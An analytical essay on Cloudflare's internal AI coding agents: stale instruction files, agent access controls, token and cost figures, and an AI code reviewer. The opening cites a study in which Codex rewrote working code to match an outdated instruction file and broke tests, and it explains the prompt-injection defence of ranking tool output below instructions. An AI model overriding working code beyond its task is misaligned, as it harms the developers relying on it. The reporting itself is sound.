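For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of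 those.

Xu and Wu argue that models follow an outdated line in AGENTS.md over the existing code because the agent program presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions, so that a malicious sentence on a web page cannot take control of an agent. To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

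Cloudflare could add that sentence to its shared settings but might regret it, because the fix works only when the code is right and the file is wrong. Cloudflare's files are partly meant to point agents to company standards that older code may not yet meet, and an agent with this instruction would keep copying the old code. A typical AGENTS.md mixes descriptions of the code with rules for changing it, and the two need different treatment.

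Other outdated lines do less damage and are harder to notice. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three real ones from public repositories and ran agents 732 times on 22 repair tasks, with each line left as it was, corrected, or deleted. One line was a test command that pointed to a folder the developers had since moved. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but because of how the agents shortened the output, the computer often reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, though this took Sonnet about two extra steps. None of them corrected the file, so the next agent would lose the same time. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any work, because it then had to figure out how to run the tests.

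AI instruction files go out of date often enough to matter. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of these files had never changed after their first version. They also cite a survey of 356 public repositories in which an automatic checker found possibly outdated references in 23%. At that rate, about 900 of Cloudflare's 3,900 repositories would eventually have one. To help prevent this, Cloudflare's automated reviewer can flag a merge request that should also update AGENTS.md. Checking at that point makes sense because the engineer who moves a test folder, for example, is the person most likely to know that the old path is wrong. Thakur and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer catches such cases.

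### Agents in the cloud

In the billing example, OpenCode runs on the engineer's computer. The April report ends with a plan for background agents, which would have the same tools but run entirely in Cloudflare's data centers. An engineer could start one, close the laptop, and come back to a finished merge request. To copy a repository and run its tests, the agent would use a Cloudflare Sandbox, which Cloudflare (2026) describes as a computer that has its own files and command line, starts on demand, and resumes where it left off.

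Security is another argument for the move. Rhea points out that an agent on a laptop could reach everything stored there, whereas a temporary cloud environment contains only what the user brings into it, and the security team can monitor that environment and restrict its connections.

Cloudflare has published more about selling this kind of infrastructure than about its own engineers' use of it. Jones and colleagues' list of announcements from August 2026 includes a new runtime that chooses a suitable environment for each of an agent's jobs. The list also has one internal example, an automated "software factory" that analyzes, sorts and routes problem reports for Astro, a framework for building websites. Its aim is to reduce the number of open reports to zero. In September, Cloudflare made it possible to run the cloud agents of Cursor, a rival to Windsurf, in Cloudflare's sandboxes, according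 to FutureCIO's *Cloudflare expands support for AI Coding Agents with Cursor Cloud Agents* (2026). This is an option for customers, not evidence about Cloudflare's own staff. The share of the company's code that now comes from background agents is unknown.

### Cloudflare OS

The larger change after April was for employees who do not write software for a living. Early in 2026, a salesperson asked Rhea for access keys to about a dozen company systems to connect them to a "SuperApp" built with AI. Many similar requests followed. Cloudflare first gave these employees the engineers' tools with a friendlier appearance, which Rhea now calls a mistake. Coding agents are good at producing code, and the company got a flood of small applications that nobody needed.

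Rhea's team then invited everyone to send unwanted chores to a "magic AI email bot", which was actually a small group of people using AI tools to do the work. They hated the job, but after thousands of requests they knew which chores came up most, and they wrote instructions that an agent could follow for each. These instructions became the core of Cloudflare OS, a workspace that runs in the browser. An employee picks a task, such as preparing a slide deck, and an agent in the cloud carries it out. The agent reaches company data through the MCP portal and models through AI Gateway, where Cloudflare can reserve the most expensive models for the roles that need them.

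Every employee got access to the product in May 2026, according to Jones and Carter's *Cloudflare OS*. That was after the period covered by the April report, so it can have added few, if any, of the 3,683 users.

In the first version, a model redid all of the work each time someone ran a task, even if the result was nearly the same as the day before. Rhea used thousands of tokens every morning on a report about help-desk tickets. In the second version, an agent writes a small program once, and that program then produces the report. Loading the report uses no tokens, and a model runs only when the task needs one, for instance to draft a reply to a ticket.

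The second weakness was more serious. MCP controls which tools an agent can call, but it keeps no record of which data the agent has seen. If an agent reads a confidential table and builds a chart from it, anyone who receives the chart also receives some of the table's data. Jones and Carter describe a replacement in which agents start with no access. A program called a Gatekeeper controls access to each outside system and can grant permissions as narrow as reading the problem reports in one repository but not its code. Cloudflare OS also logs everything an agent reads. When someone else opens the agent's work, the Gatekeepers check whether that person may see the underlying data. Reading sensitive data can also prevent the agent from sending anything out afterwards.

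The engineers' agents seem to have the same problem. An agent that can read a restricted document and write to GitLab could copy the document into GitLab, where more colleagues can see it. The April report describes no equivalent log for the coding tools.

Cloudflare released this second version as open source on 5 August 2026, and on 1 October it opened a waiting list for a version that it will run for customers (Cloudflare, 2026). Rhea reports that thousands of employees use the workspace every week and that they made more than 4,000 apps and tools in 30 days. He also estimates that it saved the sales staff over 10,000 hours in a month, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. The count of apps is firmer, but given how many unneeded applications were made earlier, it would be more useful to know how many of the 4,000 anyone opened more than once.

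## What the requests and tokens measure, and what they cost

When an engineer gives OpenCode a single instruction to fix the billing service, the agent may need ten calls to the model: four to read the ticket and the files, five to edit, test and correct the code, and one to report that the fix is ready. AI Gateway logs these calls as ten requests.

Ten model calls for one instruction would be a little above average. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, studied a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026, covering 3.2 million users and about 761 million model calls. An instruction set off 6.6 calls on average, and one in ten set off about 16 or more. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded their own laboratory's use of Claude Code and Codex and found an average of 8.8. In both datasets, nearly nine in ten calls continued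 the agent's own work, and the rest came directly from something a person had typed.

Some requests are made without anyone giving an instruction. Cloudflare's automated code reviewer starts whenever somebody opens or updates a merge request, and it made 5.47 million requests in 30 days. Cloudflare's companion post counts 131,246 reviews in roughly the same month, so each review averaged about 42 requests. Other automated jobs search the company's code for security faults, check documentation, and write AGENTS.md files. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that a growing share of agent sessions at the ride-hailing company Uber also start without a person.

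### The 47.95 million

The April report opens with 47.95 million "AI requests" in 30 days and closes with 47.95 million "AI messages" in 70 days. That total averages about 13,000 for each of the 3,683 users, or 434 a day over 30 days and 186 a day over 70. If they worked only on weekdays, the averages would be about 600 and 260 per working day.

At 6.6 to 8.8 calls per instruction, 600 requests per working day would mean the average user typed about 70 to 90 instructions a day. This is hard to believe of a group that includes salespeople and anyone who tried the tools once. Over the 70-day period, the figure would be 30 to 40 a day, which is still a lot.

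AI Gateway's request count is also more consistent with the longer period. Thakur and colleagues report 20.18 million requests in the last 30 days, or 673,000 a day. Spread over 70 days, 47.95 million messages is 685,000 a day, but over 30 days it is 1.6 million, more than twice the gateway's daily count. The 70-day average is slightly higher than the gateway's recent rate, although it should be lower, since use was presumably lower in February than in April. A "message" may not be quite the same as a "request". For instance, a coding tool could count the engineer's instruction and the model's reply as separate messages.

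OpenCode accounts for 27.08 million of the messages and Windsurf for 0.43 million, which leaves about 20.4 million, or 43%, without a stated source. The code reviewer may account for a third of these. It had been running for about five weeks by 15 April, and at its usual rate it would have made about 6.7 million requests in that time. But the reviewer is built on OpenCode, so Cloudflare may already have counted its requests under OpenCode. In that case, all 20.4 million must come from other coding tools and other automated jobs, and Thakur and colleagues give no breakdown.

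The figure of 13,000 per user therefore probably includes a lot of automated work that those users had no part in. Counting only OpenCode and Windsurf gives about 7,500 messages per user, or 150 per working day, which at the same ratios is 17 to 23 instructions a day. That is believable for someone who regularly works with an agent, but it is an average over very different people. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot's users into five types, and the heaviest type used about 50 times as many tokens per instruction as the lightest.

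### Requests by provider

Cloudflare published several other totals on the same day, and some of them appear to conflict.

| What Cloudflare counted | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI requests or messages | 47.95 million | 30 or 70 days |
| Requests through AI Gateway | 20.18 million | 30 days |
| Requests in the breakdown by provider | 14.68 million | "last month" |
| Requests from the code reviewer | 5.47 million | 30 days |
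| Tokens through AI Gateway | 241.37 billion | 30 days |
| Tokens on Workers AI | 51.83 billion | 30 days |
| Tokens for code review, April report | 24.77 billion | 30 days |
| Tokens for code review, companion post | about 120 billion | 10 March to 9 April |

Cloudflare's breakdown by provider lists 13.38 million requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (91%) and 1.3 million to Workers AI (9%), together 5.50 million fewer than the gateway's total. The code reviewer made 5.47 million requests, and the closing table labels the gateway's total "combined". Cloudflare does not explain the gap, but the breakdown very likely covers the engineers' coding tools and leaves out the reviewer.

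Workers AI handled about 15% of the reviewer's traffic, or roughly 0.8 million requests. If the published shares exclude the reviewer, including all its requests would raise the Workers AI share from 9% to between 10% and 11%. The outside companies would still have received about nine requests in ten.

The caption of a screenshot gives OpenCode's traffic as 688,460 requests a day, which is probably the figure for an ordinary weekday. The 14.68 million requests in the breakdown are about 21 times that, and a month has about 21 working days. The two figures conflict only if the daily rate is applied to all 30 days, which would make 20.7 million requests.

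### Prompt caching

The token totals are harder to reconcile because an agent resends the whole session with every call, although usually only a few lines are new (Cloudflare, 2026). Suppose the first call for the billing fix contains 20,000 tokens and each later call adds 2,000. Over ten calls, OpenCode sends 290,000 tokens, of which only 38,000 are new.

Prompt caching lets the model company skip most of the repeated work. Before writing a reply, a model processes the whole input and computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token. These numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the company can reuse the stored numbers and process only the rest. If a word near the beginning changes, the model has to process everything from that word onward again.

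According to Medisetty, customers pay a tenth of the normal input price for text that the company reads from the cache. Storing text there costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. In the billing example, storing the 38,000 new tokens for five minutes costs as much as 47,500 ordinary tokens, and reading the other 252,000 costs as much as 25,200. The total is equivalent to 72,700 ordinary tokens, a quarter of the cost without caching.

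Caching saves even more in long real sessions. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of their agents' input came from the cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company, puts the share at 99.3% for its use of Anthropic's Opus model and estimates that caching cut the cost by 88.6%. Pauses reduce the saving because stored text expires. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a call followed a tool's result, but only 84.4% when it followed a new message from the user, who had often been away for more than a few minutes.

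Cloudflare reports a cache hit rate of 85.7% for its code reviewer. Its token tables give almost exactly that rate if one excludes tokens the reviewer was caching for the first time. If those tokens also count as input, about 72% of input tokens came from the cache. Caching still helps the reviewer a great deal, but less than the published rate suggests.

### Token totals that disagree

Caching makes "tokens processed" ambiguous, since the same billing fix could be counted as 290,000 tokens or 38,000. This may be why Cloudflare's two posts of 20 April give token counts for code review that differ by a factor of about five. Thakur and colleagues report 24.77 billion tokens for the reviewer, while the companion post reports about 120 billion, the vast majority of them cache reads.

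The companion post's breakdown by agent adds up to 119 billion tokens, of which 84 billion came from the cache. Excluding those leaves 35 billion, and also excluding the tokens stored in the cache for the first time leaves 16 billion. The April report's figure of 24.77 billion falls between these two totals, though the slightly different periods may account for some of the difference. A second breakdown in the companion post, by model, adds up to only 107 billion for the same month, and Cloudflare does not explain either discrepancy.

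The gateway's total of 241.37 billion tokens may leave out many cached tokens too. It comes to about 12,000 tokens per request, whereas the Copilot data of Liu and colleagues contain roughly 60,000 input tokens per call. Cloudflare's engineers may work in shorter sessions, and Code Mode keeps tool descriptions out of the context window, but those reasons alone seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

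The largest conflict is over a security agent on Workers AI, which Thakur and colleagues write processes "over 7 billion tokens per day". At that rate it would use 210 billion a month, four times the 51.83 billion they report for all of Workers AI. The agent's figure might include cached text that the monthly total omits, the agent might run under a separate account, or 7 billion might have been a temporary rate during a large scan. The number first appeared a month earlier in Cloudflare's *Powering the agents*, which announced that Workers AI would offer Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model the agent runs on. The April report repeats it in the present tense.

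Cloudflare leaves many of its counting rules unstated, so its token totals are useful only for rough comparisons. It may have counted cached text differently in different totals, so dividing one by another requires checking this first.

### What the tokens cost

Cloudflare has not disclosed its total spending on AI, but the cost of its code reviewer gives a basis for a rough estimate. The reviewer cost an average of $1.19 per run and about $156,000 in its first month. In the April report's figures, it made 27% of the gateway's requests and used 10% of its tokens. If all the other traffic cost the same per request, the total was about $0.6 million a month. If it cost the same per token, the total was about $1.5 million. That would be $160 to $410 a month per user, and less than 1% of the company's revenue. The real amount could fall outside this range, since engineers may use a more expensive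 mix of models than the reviewer does.

Thakur and colleagues give a dollar figure for only one saving, the security agent's. They estimate that the agent would cost $2.4 million a year on a "mid-tier proprietary model" and that Workers AI is 77% cheaper, which would reduce the cost to about $550,000. The March post described the $2.4 million as "rough math" for one use "on a single codebase", but the April report omits both qualifications.

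If the 7 billion daily tokens and the $2.4 million refer to the same work, the estimate works out to about 94 cents per million tokens. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026) lists Anthropic's mid-range model of June 2026 at $3 per million. At that price, without caching, the agent would have cost $7.7 million a year, so Cloudflare's estimate presumably includes a large discount for cached text and does not look inflated in that respect.

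Still, Cloudflare sells the cheaper option and chose what to compare it with. It does not name the mid-tier model or explain whether the 77% compares list prices or the actual cost of running its own hardware. The distinction matters because Cloudflare sometimes treats its own hardware as free. In the companion post, Kimi K2.5 handled about 12 billion of the reviewer's tokens and accounted for 0.0% of the cost, though Cloudflare puts the word "nothing" in quotation marks there. Cloudflare reports that the security agent found more than 15 confirmed problems in one code base. It does not report how many the more expensive model would have found, and the saving would be less attractive if the cheaper model missed a serious fault.

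### Token use as a target

In early 2026, some companies treated heavy AI use as a goal in itself, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber urged its staff to use AI tools, particularly Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked its software engineers by usage on leaderboards. By April, Uber had spent its AI budget for the year. "I'm back to the drawing board," Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, said in an interview reported in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026).

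One of Uber's tests shows why ranking engineers by tokens is a bad idea. Medisetty had an agent run the same database queries in two ways. When the agent called the database tool step by step, and every response went into its context window, a query for 50 rows of a wide table used 1,431,594 tokens. When it wrote a short program instead, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, it used 900. An engineer who chose the first method would score about 1,600 times as high on a token leaderboard for the same answer. That query was an extreme case, but the program also used 55% to 71% fewer tokens on the four smaller queries.

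Agents waste tokens even when nobody is trying to use more of them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents running on eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. For the same model and problem, the most expensive attempt typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next one up, then leveled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A rise in requests or tokens can therefore mean that people are giving agents more work or that agents are repeating their own work.

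Small companies had the same problem. Pike discovered that his startup was spending $10,000 a week on coding agents, which he points out is enough to hire a pretty good engineer. This was partly because its cloud agents submitted unfinished changes about ten times as often as sessions run by a person, and each submission triggered more automated checks, some of which also used models. He and his co-founder cut the spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of their speed.

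Token costs remained a problem even as prices fell, because use grew faster. Rogelberg cites a Bain & Company brief, according to which the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Buying 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price raised spending to 2.75 times its earlier level. According to The Information, many firms were also struggling with Anthropic's move to charging by the token.

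### Uber's attempt to control the bill

Uber first responded with limits. In June, the Chinese business column 江瀚视野 (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* that Uber had capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens per coding tool per month, with exceptions on request. By August, Medisetty described a looser system with one spending level shared across all the interactive tools, alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending, and a manager's approval required to move to a higher level. Naga insisted that costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access", which is hard to reconcile with the June cap.

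Medisetty breaks spending down into six numbers that multiply together:

spending = users × sessions per user × instructions per session × requests per instruction × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wants the first two to grow and tries to reduce the rest. It now keeps the cached text of interactive sessions for an hour instead of five minutes, since engineers often pause for more than five minutes. It also shortens a session's history automatically at 400,000 tokens and uses cheaper models for the helper agents that a main agent starts for narrow tasks. Between February and August 2026, weekly users rose sevenfold and weekly requests 9.4-fold, while total spending stayed fairly stable from April. For one fixed model, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. In *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026), Naga also credits experiments with open-weight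 models, the kind that Cloudflare runs on Workers AI.

The formula can help check any claim that AI use has grown, including the 600% rise that Cloudflare's founders announced in May. At Uber, requests per user grew by only about a third, and new users account for most of the 9.4-fold increase. A total for requests cannot show which of the first four numbers has changed, or whether customers benefited. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the link between AI use and useful new features "is not there yet."

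### Cloudflare's tools for spending less

Cloudflare built products to address the new concern about cost. In August 2026, it released User Insights, which uses AI Gateway's logs to show each person's spending, requests, tokens and sessions. Cloudflare's *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* also presents it as a security tool, because a sudden change in someone's use may mean an intruder has access to their account. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the tool flags users with unusually expensive sessions but does not block their requests.

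On 30 September, Cloudflare added categories for tasks, models, instructions and users. Its *Identify AI model overuse with User Insights* (2026) advertises them as a way to find people using a more expensive model than their work requires.

Cloudflare introduced Auto Router the same day. *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes it as a way to balance the expected quality of an answer against its cost. A small model rates each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on earlier context, and the gateway then picks a model to answer it. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own test, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether it saves money overall depends on how much each failure costs. If an engineer has to spend half an hour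 finding and repairing a bad change, the extra failures could easily cost more than the tokens saved.

InfoQ also reports doubts about how accurate the rating of stakes remains over a long session. For example, an engineer's last message might be "yes, go ahead", which looks trivial but could approve deleting a database.

Changing models mid-session also makes caching less effective, because one model cannot use another's stored numbers. Liu and colleagues found that the cache supplied about 90% of tokens within an instruction but only 8% just after a change of model. If a session has 100,000 tokens of history, the expensive model can read them from its cache for the price of 10,000 tokens. A model at a third of the price has to process the whole history again, which costs the same as 33,000 of the expensive model's tokens. Switching saves money only after about four more calls to the cheaper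 model, even without the surcharge for storing text. Routing therefore works best at the start of a session, or for a helper agent that begins with no history.

In October, Cloudflare reported in *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) that the code reviewer's cost per run had doubled, and that prompt caching and better routing had then cut the bill by 68% while making reviews faster. If the 68% applies to the doubled cost per run, a review ended up about a third cheaper than before the increase.

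## How AI reviews the code

Once the agent finishes the billing fix, the engineer opens a merge request and waits for a review. The median wait for a first review across Cloudflare's internal projects was often hours.

Coding agents add to the wait and also make each review matter more. Engineers think about every line they write by hand but may only skim an agent's code, so the reviewer can be the first person to read it closely. In April 2025, Matthew Prince promised that "no code would ever get released without significant human review", according to AIM Research's *Matthew Prince Believes Code Now Needs Both AI and Human Eyes*. He added that no human's code would be released without AI review either.

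Cloudflare first tried existing AI review tools. Many worked well, but they did not allow enough customization for a company of Cloudflare's size. Its engineers then put a whole change into a single prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model produced vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. A list of changed lines leaves out most of the surrounding file, so the prompt may not have included the existing error handling. The engineers also had not told the model what to ignore, and a model asked to find bugs will usually list some.

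### Sorting, reviewing and deciding

The system that replaced this attempt first removes files that are not worth reviewing, such as copies of outside libraries and most code that another program generated. It keeps database migrations, which change how a database stores its data, even when a tool has labeled them as generated.

It then sorts the merge request into one of three risk tiers. The table shows the rules, along with the number of reviews and their average cost from 10 March to 9 April 2026.

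| Tier | Which merge requests | Agents | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, and any change to security-sensitive files | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

If the billing fix changes 40 lines in three files, it goes in the lite tier. If one of those files is in a folder called "auth", for authentication, it gets a full review. These rules are easy to apply but rough, because they measure risk by the size of the change and the names of files and folders. A one-line change to a setting that affects every customer would get only two agents and a cheaper coordinator model, unless its file path looked related to security.

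In a full review, up to seven specialist agents examine the change. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards, and whether AGENTS.md needs an update. Each works in its own session and can open other files or search the repository, which the single prompt could not do. Each also has a list of things to ignore. The security agent, for example, leaves out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, as well as problems in code that the merge request doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, because developers soon stop reading a tool's warnings if it constantly raises false alarms.

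The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinator agent then merges duplicates, drops speculation and nitpicks, and checks doubtful claims against the source code. In April the coordinator ran on the most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while the specialists used cheaper ones.

The coordinator posts a single comment and applies fixed rules to decide what happens next:

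- It approves a change that has no findings or only suggestions.
- It also approves a change with some warnings, if they pose no risk to live systems.
- If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any approval it gave earlier.
- It blocks the merge if there is a critical finding or a danger to live systems.

An engineer can force an approval, whatever the agents found, by commenting "break glass" on the merge request. This is useful when a service is down and needs an urgent fix.

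When the engineer updates the merge request, the system reviews it again with access to its earlier comments. It closes the comments the engineer has addressed and repeats the others. If the engineer replies "won't fix", it treats the matter as settled. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the engineer's reasons and either accepts them or argues against them.

Cloudflare describes this as an "initial pass" and not a replacement for human review. But it does not say whether a person must also approve each change or the coordinator's approval is enough, and Prince's 2025 promise depends on which is true.

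### One month of reviews

In the month to 9 April, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories, or about 2.7 reviews per merge request. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes and 21 seconds. This speed is an improvement for engineers who used to wait hours for a first comment, and the best-supported benefit in Cloudflare's data.

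Each review cost $1.19 on average, and merge requests averaged about 2.7 reviews, so checking one cost about $3.25. The price per review seems typical. A programmer who built a similar tool for another company reported on Hacker News, a discussion site, that its reviews cost about $0.90 each.

Sorting by risk had a limited effect on cost because three in five reviews were in the full tier, which accounted for 85% of the total. If every review had cost as much as the average full one, the month would have cost about $220,000 instead of $156,000. The tiers therefore saved at most about $64,000, and probably less, since small changes would be cheap to review even with all seven specialists.

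The specialists reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. The breakdown by specialist is below, with the share of critical findings calculated from the published counts.

| Specialist | Findings | Critical | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
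| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Engineering standards | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| AGENTS.md | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

In Cloudflare's table, the code quality reviewer's share of critical findings is more than twice the security reviewer's 4%, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer has the highest share. Only 35% of the performance reviewer's findings were warnings or worse, compared with 49% for code quality, although Cloudflare describes the performance reviewer's findings as above average in severity. The rows add up to 145,207, 13,896 short of the stated total. The table omits the general reviewer that handles trivial changes, which may account for the difference.

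The number of critical findings seems too high. Cloudflare defines a critical problem as one that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. The table shows 7,425 critical findings, about 250 a day. Some are repeats, because the system reports an unfixed problem again at each new review. But even if every problem were reported 2.7 times, the average number of reviews per merge request, there would still be about 90 different ones a day. Without the AI reviewer, human reviewers and tests would have had to catch nearly all of these, or Cloudflare would have had constant outages. More likely, the agents apply the critical label too freely, or the table counts findings the coordinator later dropped.

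### False alarms and missed bugs

Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used the "break glass" emergency override only 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Most merge requests never needed an override because the rules favor approval, so this figure is not a false alarm rate. Engineers can also reply "won't fix" to a mistaken finding, which isn't counted in the 288.

False alarms are a known weakness of AI reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on both correct and faulty programs and found that they systematically misjudged correct ones. Each false alarm wastes an engineer's time, and may do more harm if the engineer or the engineer's agent changes working code in response.

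The company GA technologies collects the data needed to measure this. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes the company's review system, Kleene, which runs on the developer's machine before any colleague sees the change. In an interactive session, the developer records a decision on every comment Kleene presents. Cloudflare could produce similar data, since its system already tracks which comments engineers resolved and how they replied. Publishing the share of findings that led to code changes would be more informative than publishing the number of findings.

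Missed bugs are harder to count because nobody knows about them at the time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed, then gave review agents the changes that had introduced them. A bug counted as caught if it was among the agent's top five comments. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards.

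Cloudflare's reviewer may well do worse than this. Agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on companies' private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work. Cloudflare's code is private, the models it used in April were older than Opus 5, and its reviewer averages 1.2 findings per review, which gives it fewer attempts than a system that averages five. But its agents get the company's own standards and a description of each repository, which should supply some of the missing context.

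Cloudflare claims that its system "flags real bugs with impressive accuracy" but publishes no rate of false alarms or missed bugs. It also doesn't say how many defects reached customers before and after it introduced the reviewer, which would be the most useful figure. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) proposes a good way to test a reviewer, which is to check whether the final program is more correct than the first draft and separately count the faults that the review introduced. The effect of Cloudflare's 131,246 reviews by that standard is unknown.

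### The Codex

One of the specialists checks code against the Codex, Cloudflare's collection of engineering standards. Before the Codex, guidance was spread across documents, chat threads and engineers' memories, and people who found an answer often could not tell whether it was still valid. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* explains how the company now makes and applies its rules.

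Any employee who knows the subject can propose a standard by opening a merge request. A widening group of colleagues comments on it over several rounds, and the person responsible for that area, such as security or the Rust programming language, gives final approval. Each standard separates what engineers MUST do from what they SHOULD do. In the standard for one group of internal services, for example, teams must document the format of requests and responses in a standard way, and should use a particular Cloudflare system to send settings to the company's servers around the world.

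As soon as a standard is approved, the AI reviewer can point out violations, but only as advice. The company later promotes the standard to "enforced" in a separate step. After that, a merge request that breaks a MUST rule loses its approval or is blocked, depending on severity. The delay gives teams time to adapt, and it probably also lets the owners see whether a rule produces too many false alarms.

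By the summer of 2026 the Codex had more than 60 standards, too much text to give a model for every review. An agent therefore extracts the rules into a compact list, and the reviewer opens the full standard only when it needs more explanation. Each rule has a permanent identifier, so Cloudflare can track it across systems even after somebody rewrites the standard.

In about four months, the code reviewer flagged almost 230,000 deviations from the Codex and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them (7%). The number of merge requests that the Codex stopped is probably well below 16,000, because one request can break several rules and withholding approval is milder than blocking. Reimann's opening describes the figure as 16,000 blocked merges.

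The larger number also makes it unclear whether the Codex is working. The standards reviewer made 9,654 findings in the month to 9 April, and an average of 57,500 a month is six times that. The increase could come from new rules, more connected repositories, more merge requests or a change in how Cloudflare counts findings. It could also mean that engineers and their agents keep breaking the same rules. Because the rules have permanent identifiers, Cloudflare could settle this by publishing how often merge requests broke a particular rule each month since its introduction.

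Engineers complained about waiting several minutes for a review, fixing a problem and then waiting again. Cloudflare responded with a version of the reviewer that runs on their own computers. It also introduced linters, which are conventional programs that check code against fixed patterns within milliseconds. A linter applies a rule the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run, so it is the better choice for any rule precise enough to express as a pattern. TypeScript got a linter first, and one for Rust was in development.

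Two other agents use the Codex outside code review. One reads technical designs before anyone builds them, when mistakes are easier to correct. It has examined almost 600 designs since May 2026 and rated 65% of its findings as major and 6% as critical. The other checks whether incident reports include a full timeline, the causes and follow-up actions. Of the more than 200 reports it assessed, 93% concerned incidents that were minor, internal or declared as a precaution. About 14 concerned more serious incidents, which would be the total since May if the agent assessed every report.

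### The 2025 outages and Code Orange

The Codex and the code reviewer are part of a larger reliability program that followed two global outages. The first, on 18 November 2025, disrupted many of Cloudflare's services. It was caused by a bug in the program that generates a data file for Bot Management, a product that identifies automated visitors to websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The second, on 5 December, involved a control setting in the company's global configuration system.

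In both cases, existing code assumed that its input would always be valid. The Rust program in the November outage used a command called unwrap, which takes the result of an operation that can fail and crashes the program if the operation returned an error. In December, code in another language, Lua, tried to use an object that did not exist.

In *Code Orange*, published on 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed its program to prevent similar failures. One Codex standard now forbids `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. Cloudflare argues that if it had enforced such rules earlier, both outages "would have been rejected merge requests instead of global incidents."

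This is plausible for the unwrap rule, because the command is easy to spot. But Cloudflare wrote the rules with the outages in mind, and it is always possible to write a rule that would have prevented the last failure. The rule would also have had to be in place when somebody submitted the faulty code, possibly long before the outage. And a linter could enforce a ban on one command without AI.

The other parts of Code Orange are meant to limit the damage from bugs that reviewers miss. Cloudflare used to send many configuration changes to its whole network at once. A new system, Snapstone, releases them gradually, monitors for problems and automatically reverses changes that cause them. Services that receive a file they cannot read now keep using the last good version. Updates to the system that runs customers' code go first to non-paying customers, so a bad update should affect only a small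 share of them before the system withdraws it. Cloudflare says the November change would now fail at an early stage and affect only a small percentage of traffic, even if every reviewer had missed the fault.

It will therefore be difficult to tell how much AI review contributed if Cloudflare has fewer outages in the coming years. Incidents have continued. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how mismatched settings triggered a bug in SGLang, a program for running models, and exposed cached data from some requests to others. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) recorded a partial outage of the company's control panel in November 2026. These two cases are too few to show a trend.

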